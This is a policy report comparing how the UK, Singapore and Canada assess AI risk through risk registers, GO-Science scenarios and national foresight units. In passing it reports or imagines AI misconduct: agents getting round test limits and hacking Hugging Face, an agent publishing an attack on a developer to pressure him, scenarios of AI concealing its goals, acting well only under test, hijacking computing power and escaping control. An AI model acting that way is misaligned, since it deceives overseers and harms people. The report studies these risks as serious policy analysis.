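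Heloise Dunlop called the break-up of DSIT a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank. She pointed out that the AI minister's responsibilities now span two departments, neither of which runs the government's digital service. She conceded that DSIT had struggled at first to influence the rest of Whitehall, but said it had recently got through the disruption of being set up, and three departments now had to start again. She urged Burnham to demand clearer responsibilities. A risk register depends on these, because each risk needs an owner who will act on it.

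The Institute for Government returned to the subject in December 2026 with *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, a commentary on how Burnham's government could navigate the risks of AI. On 30 November, Burnham had warned that AI could advance faster than human control and called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyber attack the week before on the work and pensions ministry.

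### What came first, the entry or the money

Most of Britain's spending on AI safety either came before the relevant register entry or was provided without anyone citing the entry, which is not what we would expect if register entries drove spending.

| Date | Spending | Sum | Could a register entry have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Taskforce on foundation models | £100 million | No. AI first appeared in the public register in August 2023, and DSIT set up its risk team that autumn |
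| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute | Grew out of the taskforce | Unlikely. The risk team was only weeks or months old |
| By March 2026 | Alignment Project | Up to £27 million | Possibly. The AI register already existed, but ministers have not connected the two |
| By June 2026 | British AI companies and hardware | £1.6 billion | Possibly, but ministers present it as industrial strategy, and it is not safety spending |

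The taskforce is the clearest case of AI safety spending that did not depend on a risk register. Ministers announced it during the surge of interest that followed ChatGPT, before AI had an entry in any UK risk register. They launched the institute seven months later at the international summit they hosted at Bletchley Park. Both decisions seem to have come from the prime minister's interest in AI rather than from a risk register.

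If the register influenced any spending, the Alignment Project is the most likely example, since it pays for basic research into the problem that the loss-of-control scenarios describe. But Narayan mentioned the project repeatedly without mentioning the register, and nobody has said when officials wrote the scenarios. The £27 million is the maximum for a consortium that includes partner countries, so it overstates what Britain alone is spending. The AI Security Institute separately advertises more than £15 million in research grants. The two figures may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice, and neither represents the institute's whole budget.

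The institute's own work is a simpler explanation for the research money. The Straits Times reported that the institute has concluded that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. A minister who believes that would have enough reason to fund alignment research. Civil servants may still have used the register to support a bid to the Treasury, but no minister has said so.

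The table includes the £1.6 billion for scale. Of this, £500 million is for investment in British AI firms and £1.1 billion is for a hardware plan, which includes up to £400 million to buy new types of chip. The total is about 60 times the Alignment Project's maximum. This ratio exaggerates the difference in priority, because factories and chips cost more than researchers, but it still shows where the government expects most of the benefit.

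### The comparison with biological security

Biological security, which covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, is the obvious comparison. It too involves technology that can do great good or great harm, and some of its worst cases have never happened. The government published a Biological Security Strategy in June 2023 and has since reported on its progress. In June 2025 it announced about £1 billion for a National Biosecurity Centre at Weybridge in Surrey, where government scientists study animal diseases. The National Risk Register also lists pandemics and outbreaks of new diseases as acute risks. The public can therefore read about the risks, the government's plan, its progress and at least some of its spending.

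With AI, the same person can read a four-page chapter on a chronic risk and a handful of parliamentary answers.

Part of the gap is understandable. Governments have dealt with epidemics for centuries and know they will need laboratories, vaccines and surveillance, but nobody is sure what equipment would contain a runaway AI agent. Much of the funding for biological security also came in response to Covid-19 and past outbreaks of animal disease, so it cannot all be attributed to the register entries. Reporting on AI risks, however, needs no scientific breakthrough. The government could publish a yearly account of who is responsible for each main AI risk, what they did about it and what they spent, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

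### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026 showed how useful the two registers were in a shock that involved neither misuse nor loss of control. Anthropic, an American AI company, had released two powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 16 June a peer told the House of Lords that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to block access for anyone who was not a US citizen. Another peer understood that the American government had acted under existing law because of security flaws, and that American companies had lost access too. According to Westminster Brief, the minister confirmed that the models were unavailable worldwide, including in the United States.

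The peers disagreed about the motive, but whatever it was, a British bank or hospital that had built a service on one of these models would have had an hour and a half to find a replacement. Nobody in the debate named a British service that had failed.

The public register had no scenario for a cut-off ordered by a foreign government, a gap that Siân Berry and three other MPs had complained about eight weeks earlier. The edition published a month after the withdrawal added an entry on digital resilience failure, which covers part of the problem because a bank that loses a vital program has to cope whatever the reason. But engineers can't fix a legal order as they would a technical fault, so the service stays unavailable until the foreign government changes its mind.

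Outsiders cannot tell whether DSIT's register covered the loss of access to AI. "The full spectrum of AI risks" ought to include it, but a team looking for dangerous behaviour by AI systems could easily miss it. The minister referred to neither register in the debate. She said that the AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies on the risks the models posed, and that the government was in touch with Washington. All of this concerned what the models could do and would not have helped a company that suddenly lost access to them.

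Her longer-term answer was the £1.6 billion, which is meant to help Britain make things that other countries cannot do without and so give it some leverage the next time. That may work over a decade, but a hospital would need a second supplier and a tested way of switching to it. An acute entry in the risk register is supposed to lead to requirements of this sort. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, said such restrictions would happen again. He proposed that the institute lead a team to train a British model "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", and the minister promised to take the idea to the department and reply.

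## UK Government Office for Science: five scenarios for AI in 2030

Scenario work is meant to prepare officials for shocks that no risk register lists, such as the withdrawal of Mythos and Fable. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) began work on its AI scenarios in 2023, as ministers prepared for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November.

### The summit papers

DSIT's *Frontier AI*, the main paper for the summit, was a discussion paper and did not represent UK government policy. It included a section on loss of control, both passive and active.

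Two annexes looked further ahead. *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, published by GO-Science in October 2023, set out a first version of the scenarios, drawing on more than 50 experts and on research done between April and September. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* judged the dangers of the next 18 months, using intelligence assessments among other sources.

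The full account of the scenarios, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024 but became public only in April 2025, according to the updated set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). For each scenario, GO-Science lists "turning points in 2025" that would lead to it, but almost a third of that year had passed before the public could read the lists.

### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

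GO-Science started with 27 questions that seemed both important and hard to answer, such as whether AI would learn to improve itself and whether chips would run short. The team grouped them into five "critical uncertainties":

- capability, or what AI systems can do and how quickly that changes
- ownership and access, or who controls the systems and who can get at them
- safety, or whether the systems behave as intended and people can understand them
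- use, or how many people and businesses rely on AI, and for what
- geopolitics, or whether countries cooperate

For each one, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and only answers requests, with a person supervising. At the high end, AI sets its own goals and improves itself. It is an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

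Two outcomes on each of five axes give 32 combinations, too many to write up. The team narrowed these down with morphological analysis, which tests which outcomes can plausibly occur together. Analysts compare each outcome with every outcome on the other axes, which makes 40 pairs here, and an implausible pair rules out all eight combinations containing it. This left 13 candidates. Experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and interesting, and the team turned those into stories, scoring each axis from 1 to 5 instead of using only the two extremes. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed to the workshops and reviews.

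| Scenario, from least to most capable AI | Capability | Use | Safety | Open access | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios rather than the five most likely ones. For example, they thought high capability fit best with tightly controlled access, but the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario combines high capability with open access.

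GO-Science deliberately left new British policy out of the scenarios so that officials could try out their own. It also chose not to include a mostly pleasant scenario, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action. Global cooperation never scores above 3, so a department that wanted to test its plans in a world with agreed rules on AI would have had to write that scenario itself.

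### The five futures

In the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario, open-source developers, who let anyone download and adapt their models, build powerful autonomous agents in the late 2020s. The agents pursue their goals with little regard for side effects, pirating software and hijacking other people's computing power. Terrorist groups use them to work on bioweapons, and scientists use them to develop vaccines and new energy storage materials.

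"AI Disrupts the Workforce" describes serious harm from systems that work properly. Large technology companies sell narrow but capable AI, some of it in robots and driverless vehicles, and businesses use it to replace staff in fields such as accounting and freight. Unemployment and poverty rise, and people protest.

In the AI "Wild West" scenario, many companies and states, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems. Criminals clone voices and faces for fraud, and authorities cannot keep up with the number of cases.

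Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge begins as 2030 approaches, when a large company launches what it calls an AGI. The system can work on one task for days or weeks. It passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. The economy is growing and people depend on AI so heavily that pausing it would be difficult.

AI Disappoints is the scenario in which AI progresses slowly. Persistent errors delay several well-known products. Investors pull out in 2025, causing a brief financial crisis, and move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing. By 2030, AI agents are still only partly autonomous, and only organisations that have overcome the practical obstacles use them. Most people are indifferent to the technology.

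The research company Thinks discussed the scenarios with 32 members of the public, who preferred the last one. One of them said, "Society is still here, and jobs are still here." This is weak evidence of what the country wants, because the group was small and the scenarios focus on risk, but it suggests that officials and the public may disagree about which future would be a disappointment.

### The judgements about 2025

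The annex on risks to 2025 is easier to check than the scenarios because it defines its probability terms as percentages. "Unlikely" means 25 to 35%, and "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20%. The deadline is less clear, since officials gave it both as 18 months from the summit, which would end in spring 2025, and as "by 2025". The checks here cover events through the end of 2025.

The UK government correctly judged that technical progress was unlikely to slow. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete about half the time. GO-Science reports that this length rose 180-fold, from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

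Officials also thought open-source models were highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones. This prediction held too, although the Chinese company DeepSeek narrowed the gap in January 2025 with a system it trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent.

Officials thought it unlikely that generative AI would "fully automate" computer hacking by 2025. That year, Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. People did the rest, so the prediction was literally correct, but a security manager who had inferred from it that attackers would remain short of skilled staff would have been badly prepared.

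Officials expected digital risks to be the most likely and most damaging, and they expected AI to amplify old threats more than create new ones. This fits the two cases of misuse from 2025 that GO-Science describes, the espionage campaign and a scheme in which North Koreans used AI to get jobs fraudulently at large American companies. However, an AI company found both through its own monitoring, which is more likely to catch digital misuse than other kinds.

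Officials wrote that barriers to building weapons, such as obtaining components and practical know-how, would persist but were falling, and that AI could speed up their decline. GO-Science, citing Anthropic, reports that in 2025 AI systems crossed thresholds for substantially raising the risk of severe misuse. This supports the direction of the officials' judgement, but the thresholds concern what a model might help someone do, and crossing one is not evidence of an attack.

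Other statements in the annex are too vague to score. Officials wrote that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, and that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge. Almost any outcome in 2026 would have been consistent with both claims.

### Where December 2026 fits

Of the five scenarios, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" most resembles the present, though AI is now less safe and less widely used than in the scenario. A few companies dominate the most capable systems, and by September 2026 the AI minister described agents that worked for hours or days with little further instruction. In the scenario, that ability appears only as 2030 approaches.

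The safety score of 4 looks too high. When OpenAI's agents got round the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, they behaved more like the agents in Unpredictable Advanced AI. GO-Science had expected such behaviour from open-source systems in the late 2020s, but it came earlier and from a leading company. AI use is also well below the scenario's score of 5. About a quarter of British firms used AI in early 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did.

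The other scenarios fit less well. In the "Wild West" scenario, one turning point was authoritarian states beginning to market cheap, capable AI abroad in 2025, which matches DeepSeek's release that January. But AI is now far more capable than it is in that scenario. The robots in "AI Disrupts the Workforce" are not yet in use on a large scale, and 99% of business use of AI is for mental work on computers.

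The AI Disappoints scenario, in which AI still struggles with complex reasoning in 2030, has already proved wrong about capability. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, and that it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous, that September. Investors did not leave in 2025 either. GO-Science conceded the point in its June 2026 update, replacing the scenario with a milder one called Slow Burn because AI was "unlikely to conclusively disappoint".

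The update also merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into the Knife's Edge scenario to form Take-Off, which has a safety score of 1. In this scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work from 2029 and conceals its goals from the people who run it. The 2024 report had treated superintelligence as only a "wildcard", possible but not likely by 2030.

Some of the new assumptions already look questionable. GO-Science describes three paths for AI capability, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. On the slow path, AI in 2030 is still poor at producing novel insights, yet AI had produced those mathematical results by October, four months after publication. Success in mathematics does not disprove the slow path, because mathematical answers are unusually easy to check and GO-Science expects AI to do best in such fields. It also expects skilled people to remain better at negotiation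 and strategy, which mathematical proofs do not test. But on the middle path, AI far outperforms experts in mathematics in 2030, and Todd thinks AI has arguably reached that level now.

In the Take-Off scenario, the American government and its leading companies decide who may use the best systems, and Britain gets them months late. GO-Science published the scenario on 15 June 2026, and the next day peers debated a real American order that had cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

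### A fair test of scenarios

The scenarios can fairly be judged by whether the range on each uncertainty was wide enough, whether the set missed anything important, and whether a reader could have used it to see early which way events were going. They can also be judged by whether anyone made a better decision because of them. A scenario isn't wrong because it fails to happen, and GO-Science declined to estimate how likely each one was. A match with later events also proves little, since five varied scenarios will nearly always contain something that resembles the news.

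The 2023 scenarios covered a good range, since the world has stayed within their extremes on all five uncertainties. When GO-Science reviewed the uncertainties for the update, it kept them almost unchanged and added only a sixth, the displacement of workers, which it had previously counted under use. The clearest omission is the foreign cut-off, which happens in none of the original five scenarios.

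The scenarios are weaker as an early warning. Some of the turning points would occur in almost any future, such as competition between companies leading to more capable systems. GO-Science also rated adoption as low, medium or high, without figures. The timeline was too slow as well, so a department that expected highly autonomous agents in about 2029 would have lost roughly three years of preparation.

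Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had also underestimated how fast AI would advance. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, were among the least accurate. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

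Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. One reason was that Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

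Forecasts made for 2025 alone were more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. They underestimated automated hacking, like the officials who were cautious about it in 2023.

The scenarios protected officials against surprise better than a single median forecast would have, because two of the five had capability at the maximum. But a reader who found those two far-fetched could plan for AI Disappoints instead, and the report gave no indication of how risky that would be. Scenarios can be checked against events if they include dates and figures, as the privately written *AI 2027* does. By Todd's account, events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described, and its figure of $38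 billion for the leading company's revenue in September 2026 was about $27 billion too low.

### Who used them

GO-Science says that departments have used the scenarios to test policies, and that the scenarios are widely used and in regular demand. It does not name a policy that failed such a test or changed because of one. No public record links a decision, budget or law to either set of scenarios.

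The only documented case, described in the 2026 update, is at the Department of Health and Social Care. Its officials treated highly capable AI as a certainty and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows. They extended the other three further into the future and asked what each would mean for patients, staff, and the health and care systems. Then they interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists to find out whether the scenarios were credible. The work is serious, and the decision to stop planning for weak AI was sensible. But the case study covers only the method, not what the officials learned about their existing plans or whether they changed any.

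Thirteen departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops for the update. Some influence may leave no trace, because a workshop can change how officials think without anyone recording it, and advice to ministers is usually private. GO-Science could still publish a list of the policies that departments have tested without revealing the advice.

The scenarios seem to have had little influence on later policy, where outsiders can compare the two. GO-Science helped develop the *Chronic risks analysis*, but the AI chapter of that analysis leaves out loss of control. In the Knife's Edge scenario, GO-Science advised policymakers to make sure that developers design ways to recall and contain a dangerous model well before anyone needs them. In October 2026, 33 months after the date on the scenarios report, the government announced that it was working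 out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

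## Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures

British departments could ignore the GO-Science scenarios. Singapore has tried to make foresight harder to ignore by putting its foresight staff beside the officials who set national priorities. The Centre for Strategic Futures is a small unit in the Prime Minister's Office, and its end-of-year greeting was signed with 14 names (Centre for Strategic Futures, 2025). The Centre began discussing AI with other officials in 2016, seven years before AI appeared in the British register.

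### From defence planning to the Strategy Group

Singapore's Ministry of Defence began experimenting with scenarios in the late 1980s. It was buying expensive equipment and needed to plan 10 to 15 years ahead, according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Conversations for the Future* (2017), a history of the work. In 1995 the government set up a Scenario Planning Office to do the same for the whole country, and in 1997 it launched the first National Scenarios. In one of them, "Hotel Singapore", the economy thrived but people came and went like hotel guests.

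Peter Ho, a former head of the civil service, founded the centre in 2009 after a series of shocks. GovInsider's *Revealed* lists several, including the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the discovery of a terrorist network in Singapore in 2001 and the SARS epidemic of 2003. Scenario planning was poorly suited to such surprises, partly because each set of National Scenarios took more than two years to complete. The new centre was set up to look for blind spots and try out other methods.

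The Centre for Strategic Futures was part of the Prime Minister's Office from the start. On 1 July 2015 it joined that office's new Strategy Group, which coordinates planning across the ministries. *Foresight* (2019), the centre's tenth-anniversary report, says this "plugged" it into the government's planning cycle. Charlene Han now directs both the futures team and the strategic planning team, according to the centre's *Who We Are*. The centre also brings together officials at deputy secretary level, near the top of each ministry, every quarter.

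If the centre's staff conclude that AI agents will soon do much of the work of junior officials, being part of the Strategy Group means the director can raise the question while ministries are still deciding how many people to recruit. A separate office could publish a report, but perhaps nobody would read it.

Under this arrangement, staff who work close to people in power may start to share their preoccupations. The centre recognises this danger and says it should be "tolerated but not embraced", like the scenario team at the oil company Shell. But in 2017 it also observed that the themes of the National Scenarios had closely tracked the concerns of the day, which is worrying for an office whose job is to notice what others have missed.

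### Matching the method to the problem

The Centre for Strategic Futures keeps foresight separate from risk management because it studies changes that interact in ways nobody can measure, which Knight called uncertainty. In its February 2026 handbook, the centre accepts that prediction works well for electricity demand or the next quarter's purchasing, but argues that shocks now overlap more often, spread further and develop faster. In 2021, for example, a ship that ran aground in the Suez Canal held up close to 12% of global trade.

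To choose a method, the centre recommends the Cynefin framework, which sorts situations by how well people can trace cause and effect.

| Situation | Cause and effect | What to do | Handbook's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Obvious | Follow the established rule | Stopping at a red light |
| Complicated | Experts can work them out | Analyse, then act | Building a bridge |
| Complex | Visible only in hindsight | Run small experiments and expand the ones that work | Reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 |
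| Chaotic | No discernible link | Act to restore order, then investigate | A flood in a district that has never had one |

A national risk register suits complicated situations, which experts can analyse in advance, but AI can also produce clear, complex and chaotic ones. Installing a recommended security update is clear, while finding the flaw it fixes is complicated. The effect of AI on office jobs is complex, so a ministry might try a retraining scheme in one industry before paying for it everywhere. An AI agent spreading through government computers would create a chaotic situation, and staff would have to disconnect machines before they understood what had happened.

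The framework is less helpful when people disagree about which kind of situation they are in, as they often do early in a crisis. Its advice on complex situations also depends on experiments that can fail without serious harm. A retraining scheme meets that condition, but a trial of an AI system that might escape its operators' control may not.

### How a signal becomes a decision

The centre divides its work into three questions, "what", "so what" and "now what". To answer "what", staff collect signals, which are recent and often small events that hint at a larger change. The team has met for an hour every Monday this year to discuss them, according to *Honing Our Edge* (Tse, 2026). One signal was an AI agent that published an attack on a software developer to shame him into accepting its changes to a project, then later apologised.

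To answer "so what", the team groups related signals and traces their consequences. It might use a futures wheel, a diagram with the event in the middle, its direct effects around it, and their effects further out. In the agent example, a direct effect might be that volunteers stop reviewing code from strangers. A further effect might be that flaws stay longer in software that hospitals and banks depend on.

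To answer "now what", officials list the decisions they face and the options for each. They can test an option by asking how it would fare in several scenarios, or by imagining that it has already failed and working out why. The centre also suggests choosing indicators that would give early warning of a particular future, and urges teams to get a formal commitment to act.

The Centre for Strategic Futures uses ratings to choose which emerging issues to study. In 2013 it identified 49, which public-sector leaders ranked by likelihood, impact and how much each would surprise the government. The exercise took 18 months. By 2017 the centre was producing five to seven issues every quarter and asking agencies to rate them only on impact and surprise. AI was one of these issues. In the latest cycle the centre has described, 18 of 40 issues rated highly on both impact and surprise, and it commissioned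 deeper research on nine.

Dropping likelihood as a criterion lets officials study a danger before anyone can estimate its probability, which is useful for advanced AI. But a vivid, remote possibility can then more easily displace a more probable one. Officials may also be poor judges of what would surprise them, since they have not noticed their own blind spots.

### Preposterous Futures, from question to output

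The most detailed AI example in the handbook is "Preposterous Futures", a 2025 project by the simulation unit of Singapore's Civil Service College, which trains public servants. The college wanted to know how it could remain useful if AI transformed learning and work. The unit first helped colleagues turn this concern into five strategic questions.

It used the questions to write four futures, each exaggerating one use of AI until it upset familiar expectations. The ideas included lessons closely tailored to each person, extreme measurement of skills, and AI systems that look after public memory. It described each future under the headings of work, workplace and workforce, so that participants could compare daily tasks, institutions and the distribution of skills and power.

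The unit then invented characters with conflicting attitudes to these worlds and built a chatbot for each world. Senior managers and specialists questioned the chatbots, which replied with snapshots of daily life. The characters also let participants raise awkward ideas without presenting them as their own, since a manager could describe an idea as something a character might think. The finished product consisted of the scenarios, characters, chatbots and a collection of small stories from the conversations.

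This is a good way to make people examine assumptions they normally leave unspoken. But a chatbot can easily invent convincing details about 2040, and participants may remember them as findings. The Centre for Strategic Futures reports three lessons from the project, all about foresight methods. It does not report that the college dropped a course, redesigned a job or moved any money as a result.

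### Advanced AI as a subject

The centre's early work on AI was mainly about ethics, regulation and jobs. It started a series of conversations on AI ethics and governance in 2016, worked with the Ministry of Manpower on automation, and held a roundtable with policymakers on how to govern AI.

The Centre for Strategic Futures' most substantial published discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI) appears to be its account of a September 2018 workshop, which it ran with two Cambridge research institutes, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Singapore centre reported that participants tended to focus narrowly on the AI of the day when discussing its effects on society, but turned to AGI when considering the long term.

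One participant warned that an AGI given only goals might become a "savant" and put all its energy into its task. That comes close to loss of control, since such a system could carry on regardless of what people wanted. He proposed raising an AGI like a child for about 15 years before letting it act on its own. Companies already sell agents that work with little supervision, without having waited that long.

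A panellist argued that researchers would have to understand the human brain before they could build human-like intelligence, because systems that learn from big data only fit patterns. Such systems have since solved important open problems in mathematics, so the argument looks like a poor guide to what AI can do.

Other warnings have held up better. Participants feared that talk of an AI race would encourage countries to cut corners on safety. One said that countries with strong AI industries might export their systems to weaker markets and make those markets dependent on them, a sort of "tech colonialism". The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable nearly eight years later showed how quickly such dependence can become a problem, although the centre's account of the workshop does not mention the possibility of a sudden government order.

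Workshop participants also discussed how governments should prepare for unprecedented events, and doubted that likelihood and impact scores could capture them. They suggested managing national risks like an investment portfolio, by funding a range of protective projects even though some of the crises may never happen. In an essay in the same report, Ho classed AI as a risk with a fast "clockspeed", meaning that governments have too little time and information to understand it.

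These were opinions at a workshop and did not commit any ministry to a plan. The centre's recent publications contain less about advanced AI. In the AI chapter of the 2026 handbook, the centre devotes one short paragraph to AI as a subject, advises readers to "observe closely", and does not discuss AGI or loss of control. None of the latest ten items in the centre's *Media Centre*, which run from December 2024 to August 2026, has AI in its title. Titles are an imperfect guide, since one of the ten items includes Tse's story about the AI agent. The centre may also have studied loss of control in older items or in private work for ministries.

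### AI as a tool

Most of the handbook's AI chapter is about using AI for foresight. The centre recommends AI for summarising material, explaining unfamiliar subjects, finding weaknesses in an argument and suggesting strange possibilities. The centre also warns that people who rely on AI without thinking may lose their own skills, and that AI cannot supply an organisation's values or priorities.

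The centre still prefers people for finding signals, though it is experimenting with AI to analyse the signals they find. Tse argues that AI underrates very recent or local events because its training data contain little about them, and concludes that AI "doesn't do 'weird' very well". This argument is weaker for systems that can search the web, as many now can. But finding recent news is easier than recognising which items should worry a government, and the centre may be right to keep that judgement for its Monday meetings.

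An office can be good at using AI and still know little about its dangers. An analyst who summarises reports with a chatbot every day learns where it makes mistakes, but not what a ministry should do if an AI agent ignores an order to stop. "Preposterous Futures" combined the two by having participants use AI to explore what it might do to their jobs, but it focused on the workplace.

### The separate risk-scanning programme

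Singapore has another central foresight body, which focuses more on security. The government launched the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme in 2004 within its National Security Coordination Secretariat. *Thinking About the Future* (2010), an article in the public service journal Ethos, describes it as a complement to scenario planning. The programme first built a software platform that agencies across government have used to scan for change. In 2012 the government gave it a programme office, which also gathers ideas for national security analysis and risk assessment.

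The Centre for Strategic Futures calls this office its "sister unit", and the two divide their work much as Britain's risk assessors and GO-Science do. The centre's 2017 history describes the programme's tools, competitions and conferences but not its assessments, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether Singapore's officials count AI as a national risk, or which ministry would have to plan for it.

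Singapore's food and veterinary authority set up a scanning unit in 2010, after melamine, an industrial chemical, had turned up in milk powder and pet food in China. It later put scanning and emergency planning in the same department. Under the same model for AI, the people who noticed the agent's attack on the developer would work alongside those who write the plan for a serious incident.

### What changed

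Apolitical's *Strategic foresight making sense of a turbulent world* says that foresight has helped the government question its assumptions and withstand shocks for over 40 years. The article refers to the government's work as "our work", so it is hardly an independent assessment. In a foreword to the 2019 report, Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, credited leaders' foresight for land reclamation, the country's water supply and the move of its main airport to Changi. But Changi opened in 1981, before the Ministry of Defence began experimenting with scenarios, so Singapore's leaders could evidently plan far ahead without a foresight office.

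Admirers of Singapore's foresight work can make a better argument from its institutions. Successive governments have kept the work going for more than three decades, and by 2017 more than a dozen agencies were doing some of their own. Over a thousand officials had played a game, based on the latest National Scenarios, that required them to pool money and social connections to get ahead. Civil servants who have practised questioning plans may do it better when something unexpected happens, even if nobody can identify a scenario that helped.

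There is less evidence that the scenarios influenced specific policies. The Centre for Strategic Futures says that the 1997 scenarios informed policy thinking, citing the National Volunteer and Philanthropy Council, which the government later set up to encourage volunteering. The council's purpose fits the fear of a "Hotel Singapore" whose residents feel no attachment to the country. But the centre does not show that ministers would have acted differently without the scenarios.

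The link to AI policy is weaker still. Singapore adopted its first national AI strategy in 2019, three years after the centre began its conversations and a year after the workshop. The centre could have influenced the strategy, but many governments published AI strategies in those years, so its influence isn't needed to explain Singapore's. *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid, 2026) describes the strategy, the bodies behind it and some of the funding, including more than S$500 million for high-performance computing. It does not mention the centre, but there is little reason to expect that in an overview focused on science and research.

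The clearest connection between foresight and AI policy is in the digital ministry. Its futures team and its National AI Group produce "CTRL+ALT+FUTURE", a fortnightly newsletter for public servants that takes a few hours to write. Each issue has a theme and three or four signals. Days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the newsletter covered open-source software and what it meant for government. Another issue featured LionGuard, a government tool for moderating content. A senior leader in the ministry then heard a presentation from LionGuard's developers, a small result that the Centre for Strategic Futures can trace to a specific article.

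The transport ministry has gone further by making its foresight staff responsible for policy. Its futures unit, set up in 2013, studied driverless vehicles, coordinated trials and served as the secretariat for the national committee on them.

### The problem of proving influence

The centre does much of its work in private. About 50 people met behind closed doors for two days at its 2024 conference, and participants produced a glossary of the ideas they had discussed. The public page for the centre's *Futures Conversation 2026* (2026) gives little beyond a theme, "K-shaped world". This privacy is reasonable, since officials may be unwilling to criticise a policy if newspapers could report their remarks, but it means most evidence of the centre's influence comes from the centre itself.

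In a presentation published by the United Nations, Johari and Wee, two of the centre's officers, list among their challenges that the effects of foresight take a long time to appear and are hard to observe. The handbook suggests looking for signs such as whether people share the work, discuss a wider range of subjects or become more confident about uncertainty. These signs are useful, but a popular workshop could produce all of them without changing any decisions.

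Yahaba, a Japanese town also featured in the handbook, collected better evidence. In 2015 about 20 people met in four groups to plan for 2060. Two groups spoke for the present generation, and the other two imagined that they lived in 2060. More than half of the priorities they finally agreed on came from the groups speaking for the future. This result can be checked because the organisers knew who had proposed what. However, the exercise was small, and some of the same people might have made the same proposals without the role-play.

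Singapore could do something similar with its emerging issues. Before a ministry received a paper on, say, AI agents, an official could record the ministry's plan and budget, then compare them with those a year later. At the pace the centre described in 2017, this would produce 20 to 28 cases a year. The government could publish the cases after five years, without sensitive details, and count the papers that changed no plans as well as those that did.

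## Canada: a ranking of disruptions and a national security workshop on AI

Singapore's foresight office stopped rating emerging issues by likelihood, but its Canadian counterpart, Policy Horizons Canada, still did so in 2024. It surveyed about 500 people on how likely 35 possible disruptions were, including one called "Artificial intelligence runs wild". Ten months later, Canadian security officials spent a day discussing far more extreme AI futures but did not score them. Canada's formal assessment of disaster risks, the National Risk Profile, does not cover AI as a hazard.

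### How AI came sixth

Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) defines a disruption as an event or circumstance that could change how Canadians live and how their society works. Staff compiled its list of disruptions from published research, interviews with experts, conversations with policymakers and workshops with foresight practitioners. They described each disruption in the present tense, as if it had already happened. The list mixes sudden events, such as a world war, with slow changes, such as an ageing population without support, whereas Britain separates acute risks from chronic ones.

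The survey respondents were officials, foresight experts and others from inside and outside the federal government. They scored each disruption's likelihood and impact from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and estimated when it could occur, from one year to ten or more years away. Policy Horizons averaged the answers and ranked the disruptions by combined likelihood and impact. The top ten includes AI and two disruptions that AI could worsen.

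| Disruption | Combined rank | Likelihood rank | Impact rank | Average timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 years (2027) |
| Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 4 | 9 | 7 | 4 years (2028) |
| Artificial intelligence runs wild | 6 | 10 | Outside the top ten | 6 years (2030) |

AI could come sixth overall without ranking high on either list because only four disruptions made the top ten on both. World war came first for impact but missed the combined top ten.

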